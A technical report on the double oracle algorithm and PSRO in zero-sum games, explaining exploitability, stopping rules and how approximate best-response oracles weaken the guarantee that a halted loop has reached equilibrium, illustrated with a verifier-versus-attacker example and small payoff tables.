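# Exploitability of restricted-game equilibria when best responses are only approximate

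## The double oracle loop and what it proves with an exact oracle

Double oracle is an algorithm for solving two-player games that have too many strategies to list. It solves a small version of the game, searches the whole game for strategies that would beat that solution, adds them, and solves again. The loop ends when neither player has a better strategy to add. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the algorithm for robot planning in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). In 2017 a group at DeepMind replaced the exact search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. In *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues credit algorithms modelled on PSRO with state-of-the-art play in StarCraft and in a variant of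 the board game Stratego.

The same loop can train a defender against an attacker. For example, the defender can be a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects proposed answers to a problem, and the attacker can be a program that writes wrong answers designed to be accepted. Whoever deploys the verifier wants to know how often the best possible attacker would succeed, which is usually more often than the attackers used in training did.

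Double oracle is attractive here because of its stopping rule. If the search for better strategies is exact, then when the loop stops, no attack in the full game can improve on the equilibrium it found, even an attack the loop never generated. The proof is short, but the step that relies on exact search is easy to overlook.

### Strategies, values and exploitability

A pure strategy is a complete plan of play. Each of the attacker's pure strategies a is a method of producing wrong answers, and each of the defender's pure strategies d is a verifier. The attacker's payoff u(a, d) is the probability that d accepts a wrong answer from a. The game is zero-sum, so the defender's payoff is −u(a, d). In the full game, each side can use any of its strategies. The defender's set has to exclude verifiers that reject too many correct answers, because a verifier that rejects everything would never lose.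 The number of strategies may be enormous, but the results below assume that it is finite.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The attacker's mixed strategy is σ, the defender's is τ, and u(σ, τ) is the average payoff when both sides draw at random from their mixed strategies.

Even in a toy case, a verifier can do better by choosing its checks at random. Suppose it has time for one check per answer. It can recompute the arithmetic, look up the citations or test the assumptions. The attacker plants one error, and each check catches only errors of its own kind. If the verifier always runs the same check, an attacker trained against it will succeed every time. If the verifier picks among the three checks with equal odds, it lets through two thirds of the wrong answers whatever the attacker does. No other mixture of checks can guarantee a lower rate, because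 an attacker that picks among the three kinds of error with equal odds gets through two thirds of the time against any mixture.

That figure of two thirds is the value of the game. In general, the attacker can look for the mixture with the best guaranteed payoff, and the defender for the mixture that puts the lowest ceiling on the attacker's payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the two numbers coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

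max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ) = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ) = v*

A pair of strategies (σ, τ) is a Nash equilibrium if neither side gains by switching strategies while the other side's strategy stays fixed. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, proves that in zero-sum games the two strategies in any equilibrium each guarantee v*, and that any two mixtures that guarantee v* form an equilibrium. A defender's worst-case loss is what the best attack in the full game gains against its fixed strategy, so a defender that plays its equilibrium strategy has a worst-case loss of exactly v*.

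A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent strategy. At least one best response to a mixture is always a pure strategy, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of pure-strategy payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them. A best-response oracle is a procedure that takes the opponent's mixture and returns a best response from the full game. An approximate oracle may return a worse one.

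Exploitability measures how far a pair (σ, τ) is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what both sides could gain by switching to their best replies in the full game:

exploitability(σ, τ) = [max over a of u(a, τ) − u(σ, τ)] + [u(σ, τ) − min over d of u(σ, d)]

The first bracket is the attacker's possible gain and the second is the defender's. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

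Papers differ on this convention by a factor of two. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PSRO, defines the sum and calls it NashConv. Schmid and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also call the sum NashConv, but use "exploitability" for the sum divided by the number of players. Other papers report the larger of the two gains. In this report, exploitability always means the sum. A pair from which neither side can gain more than ε is an ε-equilibrium. According to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an ε-equilibrium has exploitability of at most 2ε, and a pair with exploitability ε is an ε-equilibrium.

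### The loop, step by step

McMahan and colleagues studied a robot that must cross a building without being seen. An opponent places sensors in advance, the robot cannot detect them, and each step in view of a sensor adds to the robot's cost. In the terms used here, the robot is the defender, the opponent is the attacker, and u is the robot's expected cost. There are far too many possible paths to list as the rows of a table. But finding the lowest-cost path against any fixed mixture of sensor placements is an ordinary shortest-path problem, which fast algorithms solve exactly.

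The loop runs as follows.

1. Give each side one arbitrary strategy.
2. Solve the restricted game, which is the same game with each side limited to the strategies found so far. Linear programming does this quickly and returns a restricted equilibrium (σ, τ) with the restricted value v' = u(σ, τ).
3. Run both oracles on the full game. The attacker's oracle returns the a that maximises u(a, τ), and the defender's oracle returns the d that minimises u(σ, d).
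4. If both replies are already in the restricted game, stop and return (σ, τ). Otherwise add the new replies and go back to step 2.

In practice, McMahan and colleagues preferred a slightly looser test, stopping when the difference between the two replies' payoffs, u(a, τ) − u(σ, d), fell below a chosen ε.

With finitely many strategies the loop must end, since every round but the last adds at least one. In the worst case it ends only when the restricted game has grown into the full game, and it then saves nothing over solving the full game directly. The loop is meant for games where most strategies are never needed, such as paths that take the robot in circles. This worked in their tests. On maps cut into grids of up to 269 by 226 cells, with between 16 and 328 possible sensor placements, the loop finished in 14 to 47 rounds. On one map it took 18.3 seconds, while a linear program for the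 whole game took 8,713, although a shortage of memory slowed the linear program.

Both oracles in those tests were exact. The robot's oracle was Dijkstra's algorithm, which provably returns a minimum-weight path. The sensor oracle tried every placement and kept the best.

### Why the stop is a proof

Take any mixtures σ and τ at all, whether or not they came out of a restricted game. Then

min over d of u(σ, d) ≤ v* ≤ max over a of u(a, τ)

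The left inequality holds because an attacker that commits to σ gets at least the minimum over d, and v* is the most that any attacker mixture can guarantee. The right inequality holds because a defender that commits to τ loses at most the maximum over a, and v* is the smallest upper bound on the loss that any defender mixture can guarantee. These two values are equal by the minimax theorem, so v* can denote both.

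The exploitability of the pair is the distance between the two ends. In the definition above, u(σ, τ) appears once with each sign and cancels, which leaves

exploitability(σ, τ) = max over a of u(a, τ) − min over d of u(σ, d)

Two exact oracle calls give an interval that contains the value of the full game, and the width of that interval is the exploitability.

Now suppose the loop has stopped because both replies were already in the restricted game. The pair (σ, τ) is an equilibrium there, so no strategy in the restricted game beats v' for either side. The oracles are exact, so nothing in the full game does better than the replies they returned. Hence the maximum over a is at most v', the minimum over d is at least v', and

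v' ≤ min over d of u(σ, d) ≤ v* ≤ max over a of u(a, τ) ≤ v'

All the terms are equal, so the exploitability is zero, (σ, τ) is an equilibrium of the full game, and no attack gains more than v' against τ. If the loop stops on the ε test instead, the interval is narrower than ε by the same argument, so τ's worst-case loss exceeds v* by less than ε.

In this argument, the restricted game supplies only a candidate pair and the number v'. Strategies outside it enter through the maximum and the minimum over the full game, which are the two oracle calls. The same two calls would certify a candidate from another source, such as a lucky guess. If a call returns less than the true maximum, the last inequality in the chain is unjustified, even if the restricted game was solved exactly.

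In the toy verifier, suppose the restricted game so far has only arithmetic and citation errors and the two matching checks. Both sides mix evenly, and v' is 1/2. An error in the assumptions gets past both checks, so the attacker's best reply earns 1. The defender has no reply that holds the attacker below 1/2. The interval therefore runs from 1/2 to 1, which contains the true value of 2/3, and the exploitability is 1/2.

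In the next round the attacker has all three errors and the verifier still has two checks. The attacker plants a false assumption every time, and v' rises to 1. The verifier's oracle finds the third check, which cuts the payoff to 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. After one more round the restricted game is the full game, v' is 2/3, and the loop stops. The restricted value went from 1/2 to 1 to 2/3, first below the true value and then above it. Because both sides play with incomplete sets, v' alone is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value.

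### A game in which the loop gets worse before it finishes

Exploitability in the toy game also rose from 1/2 to 1 before falling to 0. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a cleaner example. Both players have the same three strategies, and the game is symmetric, so the payoff changes sign if they swap strategies. The entries are payoffs to the attacker.

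| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Attacker 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Attacker 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both sides start with strategy 1. The best reply to it is strategy 2, which gains 1 for whichever side switches, so the exploitability is 2. Both sides add strategy 2, and the loop solves the two-by-two game. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 and draws with itself, so the restricted equilibrium puts all its weight on strategy 2. But strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, and either side can switch to it, so the exploitability rises to 4. The third round adds strategy 3, which makes the restricted game the same as the full game.

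| Round | Strategies on each side | Restricted equilibrium | v' | Interval for v* | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 against 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2 against 2 | 0 | −2 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 against 3 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |

(The last equilibrium is one of several. Any mixture of strategies 1 and 3 with at least a third of its weight on strategy 3 does equally well.)

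The restricted value v' is 0 in every round because the game is symmetric and both sides hold the same strategies. The full game's value is also 0, so v' is correct from the start, even though the restricted equilibrium strategies become twice as exploitable. A steady restricted value, even one known to equal the full game's value, is therefore no evidence that the defender's strategy is hard to exploit.

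A better defender was available in the second round. If each side mixes two thirds strategy 1 with one third strategy 2, exploitability is 4/3. Anytime double oracle, a variant McAleer and colleagues propose, selects this mixture. The three exploitabilities they report (2, 4 and 4/3), together with the corresponding mixtures and the game's symmetry, determine every entry of the payoff table. They also extended the game to nine strategies a side, where double oracle increased exploitability in every round except the last.

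A loop that halts in round 2 therefore returns a worse defender strategy than the one it started with. With exact oracles, the operator can prevent this by keeping the best upper and lower bounds on v* found so far, along with the mixtures that produced them. The bounds carry over between rounds because v* is the same in every round. In this game, the operator would return strategy 1 after a halt in round 2. This method requires each mixture's true worst-case loss, which an exact oracle supplies.

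The same rise in exploitability occurs when the replies are learned. In a continuous game that McAleer and colleagues describe as hard for PSRO, PSRO needed roughly five million training episodes to return to the exploitability of its random starting point. They estimated those exploitabilities with learned replies.

### What PSRO changed

A best response is easy to compute when it is a shortest path, but hard when it is the best way to play StarCraft against a given mixture of opponents or the most convincing wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Lanctot and colleagues kept the double oracle loop and replaced the parts that do not scale.

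PSRO starts with one policy per player that acts at random. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a player observes to what it does. In each round, which Lanctot and colleagues call an epoch, the algorithm trains one new policy per player against an opponent drawn from the opponent's current mixture at the start of every episode. Because the mixture stays fixed during training, the learner faces an ordinary single-player reinforcement-learning problem, and any algorithm for such problems can be used. After many episodes, the new policy joins the restricted game. The algorithm then simulates play between the new policy and all the old ones to fill the empty cells of the payoff table, and computes the next mixtures from the table.

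Bighashdel and colleagues list three departures from double oracle. First, the replies may come from any approximate method, usually reinforcement learning. Second, the payoffs are averages over simulations, so many papers call the restricted game an "empirical game" or "meta-game". This report uses "restricted game" whether the payoffs are exact or simulated. Third, the rule that picks the mixtures need not return an equilibrium of the restricted game. Double oracle is the special case with two players and an equilibrium rule.

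v' is an estimate because the table is sampled. McAleer and colleagues filled each cell for their two card games with 3,000 simulated games. If the payoff is 0 or 1, as with an accepted or rejected answer, and the true rate is near one half, 3,000 games leave a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. A stopping rule that looks for smaller improvements than that can't distinguish them from noise. More simulation fixes this, and the number of extra games needed is predictable.

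With a different mixing rule, the loop can run out of new strategies without reaching an equilibrium of the full game. The proof used the fact that no strategy already in the restricted game beats v', which holds because (σ, τ) is an equilibrium of that game. If the rule instead returns, say, an even mixture over everything found so far, an exact best reply may already be in the set and still beat the mixture. The lack of a new reply therefore proves that the loop has reached an equilibrium only when the mixtures solve the restricted game.

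### Why large runs seldom reach the exact stop

In some games, the loop must add every strategy before it reaches an exact equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium plays each option with probability 1/3. Another example is a guessing game in which one player picks a string of k bits and the other tries to match it. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that double oracle needs a number of rounds exponential in k to solve this game exactly, even though the game can be described with only about k states. But in this game the loop comes within ε of equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, so an operator who accepts a small gap can stop early.

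Zhang and Sandholm's main result uses a game in which two players each name a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is the pure one in which both players name n − 1. But if the largest number in the restricted game is M, the best reply is never more than M + 1, because of the bonus for winning by one, so each round raises the largest number by at most one. Zhang and Sandholm then let the players enter their numbers in binary, one bit per move, so that a game with about k states offers 2^k numbers. From random starting strategies, double oracle takes on the order of 2^k rounds on average. The result does not depend on unlucky tie-breaking, since the equilibrium and the best replies are unique in every round.

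With k = 20 there are about a million numbers. In one start out of four, both players begin in the lower half, and the loop then has to climb through around half a million numbers. If both players start on the same number, each can gain 2 points by going one higher, so the exploitability stays at 4 until the last round, when it drops to 0.

These are worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm say that in practice double oracle tends to converge within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. For fully observable games and for games with a tree structure, their exponential bounds hold only if the algorithm breaks ties in the least helpful way. The ladder is an artificial game, but nobody has a test that tells in advance whether a given contest between attacker and defender contains something like it.

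Choosing the mixtures by a different rule does not help in general. Zhang and colleagues consider every rule that computes the mixtures from restricted-game payoffs alone, which covers the equilibrium rule and most of its published alternatives. For each such rule, and for any N, they construct a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies a side on which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. Their theorem assumes an exact oracle, so the failure does not come from inexact replies. The construction works because the rule cannot take account of strategies that are not in the table yet. On the same games, a rule tailored to the game reaches equilibrium within S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies that the equilibrium uses. However, that rule needs the payoffs of the full game, which are not available in a large run.

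For most projects, the computation needed for each round limits how long the loop can run. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, the robot's oracle took 90% or more of the running time, even though it was only a shortest-path search. In PSRO, every round includes a complete training run for each side. McAleer and colleagues trained each reply for 100,000 episodes in Leduc poker, a toy poker game with a six-card deck. A few dozen rounds on a large task can use up a computing budget, and McAleer and colleagues note that users of PSRO stop it early in large games.

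### Two reasons for a halt

Bighashdel and colleagues give two examples of stopping criteria for PSRO, a fixed number of rounds and an estimated gain from switching below a threshold. The pseudocode of Lanctot and colleagues has no stopping test and only counts epochs upward. Stopping means something quite different under each criterion, and a reader told only that "training ended after 40 rounds" can't tell which one was met.

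When the loop stops for lack of budget, the oracles are still finding better replies, so the operator cannot claim to have reached an equilibrium. The run's log usually contains evidence that it has not. In the three-strategy game, an operator who runs out of budget after round 2 has already recorded that strategy 3 wins 2 points against the current defender. With exact oracles, the log also gives an interval for v*, which bounds how far the current strategies are from equilibrium.

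Each epoch of PSRO, however, ends by computing new mixtures from the enlarged table. If the budget runs out then, no oracle has trained against the final mixtures, and the log contains exploitability figures only for earlier ones. Exploitability can rise from one epoch to the next, so the last recorded figure is not even a rough guide to the exploitability of the defender that goes into use. One more pair of oracle calls after the loop ends provides the missing figure.

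The loop can also halt because the oracles searched and found nothing better. The proof covers this case when the oracles are exact and the rule is an equilibrium rule, and the defender's worst-case loss is then v'. In PSRO, each search is a training run with its own limit, such as 100,000 episodes in Leduc poker. The oracle has therefore also run out of budget when it finds nothing better, and the result shows only that one learner found nothing in that many episodes.

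## What the stopping rule proves when the oracle is approximate

An oracle with a limited training budget may return a reply that is worse than the best one, and sometimes worse even than the mixture it was meant to improve on. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) handles the second case by counting a negative gain as zero. Replacing such a reply with the best strategy already in the restricted game has the same effect, because that strategy earns exactly v' at a restricted equilibrium. Below, â is the attack that the attacker's oracle returns against τ, and d̂ is the verifier that the defender's oracle returns against σ, both after any such replacement.

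### The shortfall identity

An oracle's shortfall is the difference in value between the true best reply and the reply it found:

attacker's shortfall = max over a of u(a, τ) − u(â, τ)

defender's shortfall = u(σ, d̂) − min over d of u(σ, d)

Neither can be negative. Measured exploitability is the sum of both sides' gains, computed with the replies that the oracles found:

measured exploitability = u(â, τ) − u(σ, d̂)

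Add the three lines, and the terms with â and d̂ cancel. What remains is the maximum over a minus the minimum over d, which is the true exploitability. Hence

exploitability = measured exploitability + attacker's shortfall + defender's shortfall

When the loop halts because neither oracle found a better reply, measured exploitability is zero and true exploitability equals the sum of the two oracles' shortfalls. That sum could be anywhere from zero to very large, and measured exploitability would still be zero. If the sum is positive, the halt is a false stop, meaning that a better reply existed and an oracle failed to find it.

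For whoever deploys the defender, only one of the shortfalls matters. The defender's worst-case loss is the maximum over a of u(a, τ), which is u(â, τ) plus the attacker's shortfall. After a halt, this is

worst-case loss = v' + attacker's shortfall

The defender's shortfall drops out of the bound on τ's worst-case loss because v' already reflects it. A weak search for verifiers does produce a weak verifier, but if the defender's oracle fails to find a good check, the attacker wins more often in the restricted game and the operator sees a higher v'. The defender's shortfall does matter when judging whether a better verifier exists. The value v* is at least v' minus the defender's shortfall, so τ's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by at most the sum of the two shortfalls.

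### False stops in the three-strategy game

In the three-strategy game described earlier, strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, and all other pairings draw. Suppose neither oracle can find strategy 3. Both sides start with strategy 1 and add strategy 2, as they did with exact oracles. The restricted equilibrium is strategy 2 against strategy 2, and both oracles return strategy 2 again. The loop halts with v' = 0 and a measured exploitability of 0. But either side could gain 2 points by switching to strategy 3, so each shortfall is 2 and the true exploitability is 4.

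Now suppose that only the attacker's oracle misses strategy 3. The defender's oracle finds it in the second round and the loop continues with an unequal table:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Attacker 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In the equilibrium of this table, the defender plays strategy 2 with probability 2/3 and strategy 3 with probability 1/3, so both of the attacker's strategies earn −2/3. The attacker mixes strategies 1 and 2 in the same proportions, and no defender strategy can push the payoff below −2/3. The loop halts with a measured exploitability of 0, and the operator expects the defender to win 2/3 of a point per game. But the missed attack earns 2 points against strategy 2 and nothing against strategy 3, which averages 4/3. The attacker's shortfall is therefore 4/3 − (−2/3) = 2 and the defender's is 0, so the true exploitability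 is 2.

If instead only the defender's oracle misses strategy 3, the attacker mixes strategies 2 and 3, the defender mixes 1 and 2, and the loop halts with v' = 2/3. True exploitability is again 2, but the attacker can gain no more than the 2/3 that the operator expects.

| Which oracle misses strategy 3 | Final defender | v' | Worst-case loss | Measured exploitability | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
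| Both | Strategy 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Attacker's only | 2/3 strategy 2, 1/3 strategy 3 | −2/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 2 |
| Defender's only | 2/3 strategy 1, 1/3 strategy 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows have the same exploitability, but the operator is badly wrong about the defender in one and exactly right in the other. Exploitability sums both sides' errors, so even its true value is a coarse measure for someone who plans to deploy only the defender.

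An operator could catch the error in the middle row because the game is symmetric, so its value is 0 and no defender can hold every attacker to −2/3. This check would not reveal an error in the top row, where v' equals the true value. It also can't be applied to a contest between a verifier and a writer of wrong answers, because that game is not symmetric and its value isn't known in advance.

### What each kind of guarantee is worth

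An operator can bound the shortfall only by knowing something about the oracle. Assuming the payoff table is exact, the table shows how different guarantees for the attacker's oracle limit the defender's worst-case loss after the algorithm halts at restricted value v'.

| Guarantee for the attacker's oracle | Bound on the defender's worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Exact | v' |
| Within ε of the best reply | v' + ε |
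| At least a fraction α of the best reply, with payoffs of zero or more | v'/α |
| Within ε, with probability 1 − δ on each call | v' + ε, which may fail with probability up to Kδ after K rounds |
| None | The largest payoff in the game |

#### Within ε of the best

If both oracles always return a reply within ε of the best, a halt proves that neither side can gain more than ε, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium with exploitability of at most 2ε. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for games with finitely many strategies. At the halt, the restricted game already contains a reply within ε of the best. No reply in the restricted game beats v', so the best reply in the full game beats v' by at most ε.

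Their lemma assumes an ε-accurate oracle in every round, but the argument about stopping uses only the final pair of calls. Poor replies in earlier rounds slow the algorithm but don't weaken the conclusion.

Some convergence theorems use ε differently, for the stopping tolerance, which is the measured gap at which the operator lets the loop halt. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) proves such a theorem for games in which a strategy is a vector of real numbers, so each side has infinitely many strategies. The theorem assumes that the strategy sets are closed and bounded, that payoffs vary continuously, and that best responses are exact. The loop then reaches an ε-equilibrium in finitely many rounds for any ε above zero. With ε = 0 it may run forever, although some subsequence of its mixtures still converges to an equilibrium.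 If best responses are inexact, their errors add to the measured gap. If the loop halts at a measured exploitability of 0.01 and each player's oracle is accurate to within 0.05, the true exploitability may be as high as 0.11.

In their one-dimensional experiments, Adam and colleagues found replies by trying every point on an evenly spaced grid. This oracle is approximate, but its shortfall can be bounded, which is rare. In one of their games, both players choose a number between −1 and 1, and the maximising player receives 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y. The slope of this payoff is at most 11 in x and 10 in y, ignoring sign. On a grid with points 0.001 apart, the best reply lies within 0.0005 of some grid point, so the shortfalls are at most 0.0055 and 0.005. A measured exploitability of zero would then prove that the true exploitability is below 0.011. The calculation needs a grid that covers every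 strategy and a limit on how fast the payoff changes between grid points, and neither is available when the oracle is an attacker that writes text.

Other theorems cover a learning rule instead of the restricted equilibrium. In a method McAleer and colleagues use inside their anytime variant, the defender repeatedly adjusts its mixture over the verifiers it has, and the attacker answers each new mixture with a best response from the full game. The rule keeps the defender's regret R low, where R is its total loss over n steps minus the loss it would have suffered by playing its single best verifier throughout. McAleer and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the result is at most R/n, using an earlier argument from *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* by Johanson, Bard and colleagues.

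That bound, too, assumes exact best responses. The averaging argument behind it extends to inexact ones at a simple price. Let w be the lowest worst-case loss that any mixture of the defender's current verifiers can achieve, and let the defender deploy the average of its n mixtures. Then

worst-case loss ≤ w + R/n + average of the attacker's n shortfalls

The best attack on the average mixture earns no more than the best attacks on the individual mixtures earn on average. At each step, the best attack earns what the oracle's reply earned plus that step's shortfall, and the regret bound limits the replies' average earnings. As the number of steps n grows, R/n goes to zero because the regret R grows more slowly than n, but adding steps does not reduce the last term, the average shortfall.

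Dinh and colleagues prove a similar result for their online version of double oracle, in which each side updates its mixture at every step and adds its reply to the opponent's average play only if it doesn't already hold that strategy. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε-accurate replies, a player's average regret after T steps is at most √(k log k / 2T) + ε, where k is the number of strategies it ends up holding. If its opponent also follows a low-regret rule, the average strategies approach an ε-equilibrium. With k = 20, the square-root term falls from about 0.055 after 10,000 steps to 0.0055 after a million, while ε stays the same.

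Dinh and colleagues write that their theorem "paves the way" for reinforcement learning in games such as StarCraft, but the theorem takes ε as given and doesn't show how to establish that a learned reply is within ε of the best. In their poker experiments, they computed exact replies by traversing the game tree and imitated PSRO's inexact replies by adding random noise.

#### At least a fraction α of the best

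Many hard search problems have fast algorithms that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value. Suppose payoffs are never negative and the attacker's oracle always returns an attack worth at least α times the best one, with α between 0 and 1. When the stopping rule triggers, the oracle's attack is worth at most v', so the best attack is worth at most v'/α. With α = 1/2, a verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers in the restricted game accepts at most 4% against any attack. If it accepts 60%, the bound is 120%, which is uninformative because the rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

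At v' = 0 the bound is 0 for any α, however small, but this requires an oracle that can find even extremely rare successes whenever they exist. If the best attack succeeds once in a million attempts, an oracle with α = 1/2 must find one that succeeds at least once in two million. The guarantee also depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the game strategically unchanged but changes what "half of the best" means, and a fractional guarantee makes little sense with negative payoffs, as in the three-strategy game.

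*Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) proves the main theorem for oracles of this kind. One of its examples is a delivery company that must choose a route each day before it knows the traffic. Finding the shortest route is intractable even when the traffic is known, but fast algorithms find a route at most α times as long as the shortest (α is at least 1 because the company minimises a cost). Kakade and colleagues build an online method that calls such an algorithm as a subroutine. After T days, the method's expected average cost exceeds α times that of the best fixed route by at most a constant times αn/√T, where n is the number of quantities that describe a day's traffic.

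The comparison has to be with α times the best cost, not the best cost itself. *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (2017) points out that an approximation algorithm cannot efficiently find even the best fixed decision in hindsight. The method also has to be built for inexact replies. Kakade and colleagues show that an older method, which adds random noise to past costs and then asks for the best reply, can fail when an approximate oracle replaces an exact one.

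Kakade and colleagues assume that costs lie between 0 and 1, that costs are linear in the day's quantities, and that the opponent's moves are fixed in advance. These assumptions limit how the result applies to a verifier. An expected acceptance rate satisfies the first two, because it lies between 0 and 1 and is linear in the attacker's probabilities. But n is then the number of possible attacks, unless the payoff has a more compact description, and the bound grows in proportion to n. The third assumption does not hold in double oracle, because the attacker reacts to the defender.

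When both oracles are accurate only to within a constant factor, the two factors multiply. Suppose the attacker's oracle finds at least half of the best payoff and the defender's oracle finds a verifier that lets through at most twice the minimum. If the algorithm halts at v', then v* lies between v'/2 and 2v', and the defender's worst-case loss is at most 4v*. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) gives the same combined factor in a more general setting, where a player tries to steer its average payoff vector into a target set. With approximate oracles for both sides, the player can reach only a target enlarged by a factor of the player's ratio divided by the adversary's.

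#### Within ε, most of the time

Randomised searches usually guarantee only that, for any mixture the oracle faces, its reply is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Reinforcement learning has theorems of this form for problems whose states fit in a table.

Suppose each search has a probability δ = 0.01 of missing a better response that exists, and the loop halts in round 20. Because a failed search can itself cause a halt, we can't conclude that this halt is sound with 99% confidence. For example, suppose the defender patches each new attack before the attacker's oracle searches for the next one. The defender then has nothing to add on the attacker's turn, so a single failed search ends the loop. If a better attack exists on each of 20 such turns and the failures are independent, the chance of a false stop during those turns is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Every halt during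 those turns is false, so a halt gives the operator no assurance that the search was successful.

A valid statement must cover every call that could have ended the loop. The probability that at least one of K calls fails is at most Kδ, whether or not the failures are independent. This bound is 0.20 for 20 rounds if we count only the attacker's calls, which are what matter for the worst-case loss. At 100 rounds it reaches 1 and is no longer informative.

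The operator can get a much stronger guarantee by making one more call after the halt. This means freezing the defender and running the attacker's oracle again from scratch with new random numbers. Because the defender was fixed before this call and the decision to make the call did not depend on its result, the call fails with probability at most 0.01. If it finds nothing better than v', the operator can claim a worst-case loss of at most v' + ε, using a procedure that errs at most 1% of the time, compared with 20% for the call that triggered the halt.

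The advantage shrinks with each repeat of the extra call. When the call finds a better attack, the sensible response is to add it and resume training, and the next halt then needs another extra call. Five such calls at δ = 0.01 raise the bound on the total failure probability to 0.05. An operator who doesn't know how many calls will be needed can allow a failure probability of 0.005 for the first and halve it for each later call, which keeps the total below 0.01.

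Repeating each oracle call reduces δ if failures are independent. Running the oracle twice per call and keeping the better reply cuts a failure rate of 0.01 to 0.0001, which lowers the bound for 20 rounds from 0.20 to 0.002. But if the oracle systematically overlooks a certain kind of attack, every repetition will too. A proof that covers every opponent mixture rules this out for a single call, but a failure rate estimated from past runs does not.

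#### No guarantee

Deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, gives none of these assurances on the problems for which people use PSRO. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* that training replies in PSRO needs a great deal of data and is not guaranteed to find a good one, especially in complex tasks. McAleer and colleagues say that the deep-learning version of their anytime method lacks the guarantees of the exact version. They add that the anytime method can get stuck at high exploitability if its oracle keeps returning replies it already has, and that new replies may be hard to find with reinforcement learning.

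Some theorems about PSRO variants look stronger than this, but at least one describes an idealised learner. Zhou and colleagues prove that the inner loop of their algorithm converges to equilibrium at a rate that includes a term for the player with access to the full game. The term shrinks with that player's experience, as it would for a low-regret learner. In the implementation, this player is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and such a network has no regret bound.

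Without a guarantee about the oracle, we have only a lower bound on how much each player could gain. Bighashdel and colleagues state that approximate best responses give this bound, and that the estimate improves with the quality of the oracle. If the oracle finds an attack that succeeds 30% of the time, the defender's worst-case loss is at least 30%, however good the oracle is. If the best attack it finds succeeds 2% of the time, the worst-case loss could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

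Lower bounds also cannot rank two defenders. Suppose the oracle finds attacks that succeed 5% of the time against one verifier and 10% against another. If the best possible attacks succeed 45% and 10% of the time, the first verifier is the worse one to deploy, despite its better score. The same problem affects published comparisons between algorithms. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that researchers can compute exploitability exactly only in small discrete games, and must use learned replies in larger or continuous ones. McAleer and colleagues used learned replies for the card game Goofspiel and for their continuous game, training them from scratch against saved versions of each player with the same learning settings as in the original training. Starting from scratch guards against one unlucky run, but the measurement will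 still omit any attack that those settings can't reach.

*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* estimates exploitability with less computation by training no new replies for the measurement. It takes the largest gain from switching to any policy in a fixed test set or any that PSRO has already generated. This is also a lower bound, and how far it falls below the true value depends on how the researchers chose the test set.

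### Errors in the payoff table

Everything above assumes the restricted game's payoffs are known. In PSRO they are averages over simulated games, which adds a separate error. Unlike the shortfall, this error has a bound that can be calculated.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent games differs from the true payoff by more than η with probability at most 2·exp(−2mη²). In a table with C cells, the probability that at least one cell is off by more than η is therefore at most 2C·exp(−2mη²). In their poker experiments, Zhou and colleagues had each standard algorithm learn 100 policies and play 1,000 games for every pairing, or 10 million games for 10,000 cells. Training the replies took only another million games. If the entries in a table of that size are acceptance rates, each estimated from 1,000 games, then all 10,000 are within 0.08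 of their true values with probability at least 95%.

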